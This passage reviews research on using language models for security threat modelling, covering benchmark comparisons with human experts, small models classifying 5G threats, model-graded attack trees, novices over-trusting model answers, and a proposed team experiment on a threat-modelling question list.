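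*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models from six tools on two systems that identify people by their physical features. The tools' results somewhat resembled those of human novices and experts, but their relative performance was low, and they were especially poor at finding the threats that experts found. Prompt wording affected the results about as much as the model's reasoning ability did. Software matched the threats by comparing sentences, so it may have missed some matches where a tool and an expert described the same threat very differently.

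*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats that weren't among the 745, but their results lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work. All three models are now old, so current ones may have narrowed the gap.

A weaker model may be unreliable even at sorting threats that someone else has found. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, asked eight relatively small open models to assign STRIDE types to six threats to 5G phone networks. They tried 52 configurations and didn't consider the results good enough for reliable threat modelling. Models with extra training on security or telecoms text weren't consistently better than general ones. Six threats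 is a small sample, but the finding is relevant to teams that might use such a model to keep their designs on their own machines.

Researchers also use language models to grade the results. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes software in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 draws attack trees, diagrams of the steps that could lead to an attacker's goal. A panel of language models scored the trees. A judge from a different model family was within one level of the panel's scores 97.6% of the time, but both could be wrong. The paper warns that a model may share blind spots with the one it is grading.

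The software in *ThreatForest* has some sensible protections against invented threats. It bases the analysis on evidence from the code, rejects any threat that mentions a component that doesn't exist, and prompts an expert to flag false ones. The first two protections could catch a threat to a payroll tool that the shop's assistant doesn't have, but not an unrealistic threat to a tool it does have, so the result still depends on the expert.

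Beginners may be poor at checking a language model's answers about security threats. In a pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), 41 participants judged whether threats were real. Groups with access to a language model accepted more false threats. All 21 people in those groups took the model's first answer, and only two of them had any practical security experience. This result was preliminary, and the participants' inexperience may explain part of it. Even so, the product teams most likely to want an automatic threat model are those with no security specialist, and they are the least able to correct it.

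### Has anyone tested a list of questions?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of a question list like the four attack-context questions. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recommend research on checklists, which their survey participants had asked for. Scandariato and colleagues had already called for more experiments on checklist-based approaches in 2015.

Elsharef, Zeng and Gu come closest to testing whether asking threat-modelling questions helps a team find more threats, but their study doesn't show whether it does. They had a language model answer two such questions from design documents, and more than 75% of the answers met human evaluators' expectations. That result is useful to know before letting a model fill in an intake form.

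In a simple experiment, researchers could give every team the shop's draft design, with "find order" and the staff refund endpoint among its known flaws. Half the teams would use STRIDE alone, and half would answer the four questions first and then use STRIDE in the remaining time. The researchers would count the flaws each team found and missed, and the false threats it reported.

The number of correct threats varies so much between teams that a study needs many of them. If teams varied as much as Scandariato's did, the researchers would need about 27 in each group, or 216 people in teams of four, for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in correct threats. A company that does eight full reviews a month could reach 54 teams in about seven months, giving the questions to a random half of them. It would have to count threats that reviewers later confirmed, because nobody has a complete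 list of the flaws in a real design.
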